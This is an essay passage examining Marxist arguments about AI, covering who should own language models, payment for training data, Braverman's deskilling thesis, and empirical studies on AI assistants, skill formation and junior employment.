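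In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) keeps the 2040 date and criticises left-wing writers who dismiss the technology as a trick. One target is a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1*, which said that AI's progress was already slowing. Villarreal was plainly right to reject that claim. But Villarreal concedes that the recent mathematical results came largely from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them. An artificial universal machine would have to invent better ways of working and have a robot body capable of general physical work.

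In *Still far from human* (2023), the economist Michael Roberts argued that AI was unlikely to raise profit rates or rescue capitalism from its long depression. In *AI: heading for the Holy Grail?* (2026), he recalls once quoting the economist William Nordhaus, who put a takeover by AI and robots about a century away, and notes that the leading firms now consider it close. He writes that their aim is "the ultimate in maximising profitability by doing away with workers". This aim is compatible with his earlier argument, because the first firm to automate can undercut its competitors and earn more, even if profit falls for everyone once they have all followed.

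Pasquinelli reads the formula as a cycle. AI replaces workers at first, then creates new jobs and more surplus value, until its products saturate the market and profit falls again. Workers' resistance starts the next round by raising the cost of labour, which encourages owners to automate. This is plausible, since earlier machinery created new kinds of jobs, but any movement in profits would fit the cycle unless Pasquinelli says how long each phase should last. His reading also assumes that there will always be new work that people do better than machines. Ernest Mandel, the Marxist economist on whom he relies most, saw the elimination of living labour as an "absolute inner limit" to capitalism.

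### Who should own the models?

The technosphere essay proposes abolishing intellectual property and making AI public infrastructure, either through nationalisation or through competing communities of producers on the model of Wikipedia. More modestly, it suggests taxing the energy that data centres use to fund schools and universities, and later using productivity gains to fund a basic income. Unlike most of the alternatives, an energy tax falls on computing power, which is the scarce resource. Nationalisation raises the question of which public should own a model, since people all over the world wrote the training text but only one state would take over the company.

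Cooperatives avoid handing control to a state. Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, explores data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it, and computer networks that many groups run jointly. He calls such experiments "fragile, partial, interstitial". Huang favours cooperatively owned platforms but admits that they are far too small to challenge the existing order. A data cooperative could bargain over new data, but it has little power over a model that already exists, and it would still have to rent chips.

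*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) describes personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person" and calls for limits on their use that hold even when somebody has clicked to consent. It also takes up earlier proposals to treat data as labour, because users supply an essential input and get little of the value. The argument is strong for medical records or private messages, which are about particular people, but it does not apply to the rules of grammar or the workings of a spinning mule, which no one person can claim.

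Payment to authors has the same difficulty. The Anthropic settlement pays for books because they have identifiable owners, but it gives nothing to the people who answered questions on forums. If a firm divided $1 billion among everyone whose writing is in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, in proportion to length, a novel of 130,000 tokens would earn about $9 and a forum post of 100 tokens less than a cent. Villarreal objects that stronger copyright would mainly protect a small group of artists who already own valuable rights, and that it would be hard to enforce now that the datasets and code are in circulation.

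It is consistent to want authors paid and to believe that the knowledge in the models is collective, since an author has a claim to a particular book. But the belief that the knowledge is collective cannot justify paying individuals for it. If the value of a corpus comes from millions of people writing in a shared language about things they learned from one another, dividing it into private shares treats collective knowledge as private property, which is the mistake Marxist critics accuse AI firms of making. A public fund or a common right of access would fit the critics' argument better.

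## Are language models deskilling knowledge workers?

Authors can sue over a copied book, but most knowledge workers have no such claim to what they know. A support technician who can quickly tell why a customer's payroll software has stopped working can still bargain with that knowledge, because her employer would need months to train a replacement. If the employer trains a model on her conversations, and the model can then coach a newcomer through the same fault, she becomes easier to replace even though she has lost none of her skill.

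### Braverman's account of scientific management

The Marxist version of this argument comes mostly from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a metalworker and economist. Braverman started from what he named the Babbage principle, that an owner who divides a job into parts can buy exactly the skill each part requires. Suppose a job takes ten hours, only two of them difficult. A skilled worker paid £30 an hour costs £300. If that worker does only the difficult part and someone paid £10 an hour does the rest, the cost falls to £140.

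The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor built a system of management on this principle. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* describes the three steps Braverman found in it. Managers first gather the workers' knowledge, which Taylor proposed to reduce to "rules, laws, and formulae". They then separate planning from doing by moving the "brain work" from the shop floor to a planning department. Finally, they use their monopoly on this knowledge to control each task, for instance by giving workers detailed written instructions a day ahead. Taylor said the system would reach its full potential only when cheaper "men of smaller caliber and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

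Commentators find all three steps in AI. *Marx on AI* (Dillow, 2026) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that vendors sell AI as a way to "distill and package up the skill and discernment of workers", which corresponds to the gathering of knowledge. Doctorow adds that a boss with such a tool can order a drawing or a set of accounts without knowing how to produce either, which separates planning from doing. The third step, control of each task, appears in Pasquinelli's description of AI as imposing a new division of labour on society and running it "like a vast planetary automaton".

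The comparison with Taylorism is strongest on the collection of workers' knowledge. Taylor's managers had to write that knowledge down as rules, whereas a model can learn from examples of work that nobody knows how to put into rules. The comparison is weaker on the separation of planning from execution, because Taylor reserved planning for managers, while a chatbot will explain a balance sheet to a clerk as readily as to a manager. On control over how the work is done, the comparison holds for a system that scripts every reply a worker sends, which is close to Taylor's instruction cards, but not for an assistant that the worker consults at will.

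### Who loses, and who decides?

In *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, Pasquinelli forecasts that AI will probably downgrade the middle class rather than the working class. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning takes far less computing power to automate than perception and movement. Office work, including management, therefore now looks easier to automate than manual work or care. This is a reasonable forecast about tasks, but manual workers' pay could also fall if office workers who lose their jobs compete for manual ones.

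In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli also says that workers already have to buy tokens to work, and so pay for "automating part of their own work". A freelance programmer with an AI subscription is an example. Craft workers have always bought labour-saving tools, but they own those tools, whereas the programmer has to keep paying the model's owner.

Dillow objects to the word "we" in recent books that ask what "we" are doing to ourselves with technology, arguing that capitalists will make most of these decisions in their own interests. Dillow's examples include CCTV and barcode scanners, which weakened low-skilled workers' position by letting firms watch them more closely. Even people who feel that they work for an algorithm work for whoever owns and controls it. Socialist Voice's *A Marxist View on AI* (2026) makes a similar point about advertising by AI companies, which promises relief from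 repetitive tasks. Marx wrote that lightening work was "by no means the aim" of machinery under capitalism.

If Dillow is right, a model's effect on workers depends on how employers use it and can't be inferred from the model's abilities alone. "Deskilling" can also mean several things. If a translator's agency buys a translation model, she may lose her fluency through lack of practice. The agency may redesign the job so that a lower-paid worker can do it by correcting the model's drafts, even though the translator's own ability is intact. Or it may stop using translators. The essays on AI and Marx tend not to distinguish these outcomes, but the evidence for each is different.

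### When a job needs less experience

The best evidence on the redesign of jobs comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had further trained an early GPT model on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer, much as Taylor studied the most skilled workers to set methods for the rest.

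Agents received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. New agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour, and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

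Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software failures to test whether agents had learned anything from the assistant. When it was down, agents who had used it for several months handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, and a shorter chat is not always a better one. Still, the results suggest that agents had not lost ability.

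The novices became more skilled while the job came to require less experience. The second change is the one that matters for bargaining power, because an agent who has spent six months learning the work is worth less to the firm if a newcomer with the assistant can match her after two months. But the study has no data on pay or on the firm's total demand for labour, so it cannot show that anyone's position got worse. It did find that customers were more polite and fewer new agents quit.

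The best customer-support agents have the strongest grievance, because the model learned from their conversations but helped them little. They also increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the model may be worse if skilled people contribute fewer original answers, and ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide.

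Other studies also find that AI helps weaker performers most, though there are exceptions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites an experiment in which small business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4, and the more successful owners did better while the less successful did worse. It also cites a study of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. That study compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their new abilities when they lost access to it. This is closer to what Braverman feared, since the consultants could do skilled work without acquiring the skill.

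### Do people lose the ability?

Shen and Tamkin, both working with the AI company Anthropic, ran a randomised trial in which they asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Average completion times did not differ significantly, though four people, all without AI, ran out of time on the second task.

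From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the tool.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
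| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. The trial measured learning over about an hour, among people told to work as fast as they could. It shows that they failed to gain a skill, but it didn't test whether they lost one they already had. Programmers now often hand whole tasks to AI agents instead of questioning a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect this to reduce learning further, because composing a question requires some thought.

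The most direct evidence for the loss of an existing skill comes from medicine, and involves an image detector rather than a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

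A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients. But the study was not randomized, so the mix of patients or the season may explain part of the change. The same review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It is unclear why the doctors got worse without their software while the support agents got better without theirs. Perhaps the difference is that the agents' software gave them worked examples to imitate, whereas the doctors' software showed them where to look.

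### Are the jobs disappearing?

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published a study of monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. This estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

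Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar pattern in the job histories of 62 million people at 285,000 US firms. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records up to 2024, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

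The American results are not conclusive. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which may have hurt young programmers in particular. The Danish study measures average effects across workers, so it could miss a fall in junior hiring. On this evidence, junior hiring in the United States has probably slowed, but there is no sign of a general collapse in office work.

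This fits poorly with Braverman's account. Under the Babbage principle, employers should keep cheap novices and dismiss expensive veterans. The assistant in the support study seemed to make that possible by bringing novices closer to the level of the best agents. But in the payroll data, veterans keep their jobs while novices struggle to find work. A likely reason is that employers save more in wages when a model does a novice's work than when it helps the novice do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had warned that firms might respond to the support study's results either by hiring more novices or by developing systems to replace them.

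Pasquinelli's forecast fits the evidence a little better. The American losses are in white-collar occupations, as he expected, but so far the divide is clearer between young and older workers than between the middle class and the working class. The losses could still lead to deskilling in the long run. If firms train fewer juniors, they will later have fewer experienced people, even if no individual loses any skills.

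### New tasks and resistance

Economists usually reply that technology creates work as well as destroying it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose model Pasquinelli summarises, distinguish three effects. Machines displace workers from some tasks. They also lower costs and prices, which raises demand for goods and for labour. The third effect, which they call the reinstatement effect, is that machines lead to new tasks that need new skills.

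History supports this reply. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo do not say that new tasks always make up for the old ones. In 2019 they found that, over the previous three decades, automation in the United States had displaced workers faster than before, while new tasks had emerged more slowly. The most obvious new task that language models create is checking their output. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that people who learn a subject with AI may be least prepared for this task, since the assisted group fell furthest behind in finding errors.

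Workers can also resist. Ernest Mandel argued that Taylor's system was partly an attempt to break craft unions' control over their work. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The strike shows that workers can negotiate the terms on which a model enters their job, though the screenwriters had a strong union in an industry that could not easily replace them. Pasquinelli points to "algorithmic resistance" among gig workers, who find ways to work around the software that manages them. The support agents ignored the assistant more than half the time, but they were free to do so because the company had designed the tool that way.

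### Is it a mistake to blame the machine?

Rellihan (2023), in *On ChatGPT and the Forces and Relations of Production*, argues that many critics of AI suffer from "technology fetishism", meaning that they mistake how capitalist firms use a technology for a property of the technology itself. In Rellihan's view, AI is not inherently better suited to private profit than to social goods, so critics should direct their objections at capitalism, which stops AI from freeing people from burdensome work.

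Braverman would have agreed with much of this. According to Monthly Review, he thought machinery could reunite work that the division of labour had broken up. Adam Smith's pin factory split pin-making into separate operations, and a single machine now performs them all. Braverman thought such a machine would suit a group of workers who ran it together and took turns designing, repairing and operating it, but that capitalism kept dividing the work anyway. Jacobin's *What a Marxist Classic Can Teach Us About Embracing AI* (2023) applies the same hope to AI, arguing that workers who controlled their own work could use technology to escape drudgery.

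The evidence on jobs mostly favours this reply. The support company could have replaced agents with its model but used it to advise them instead. Whether an employer turns higher productivity into shorter hours, higher pay or fewer junior posts is also a decision about money and power, as Dillow says.

The reply is less convincing about the loss of ability. A programmer in a workers' cooperative who lets a model write all the code will probably learn as little as one in a private firm, and a doctor in a publicly owned hospital could just as easily come to rely on highlighted images. Ownership still makes a difference, because an employer who pays only for speed discourages people from stopping to ask how the code works. But a cooperative would also have to set aside time for practice without the machine.
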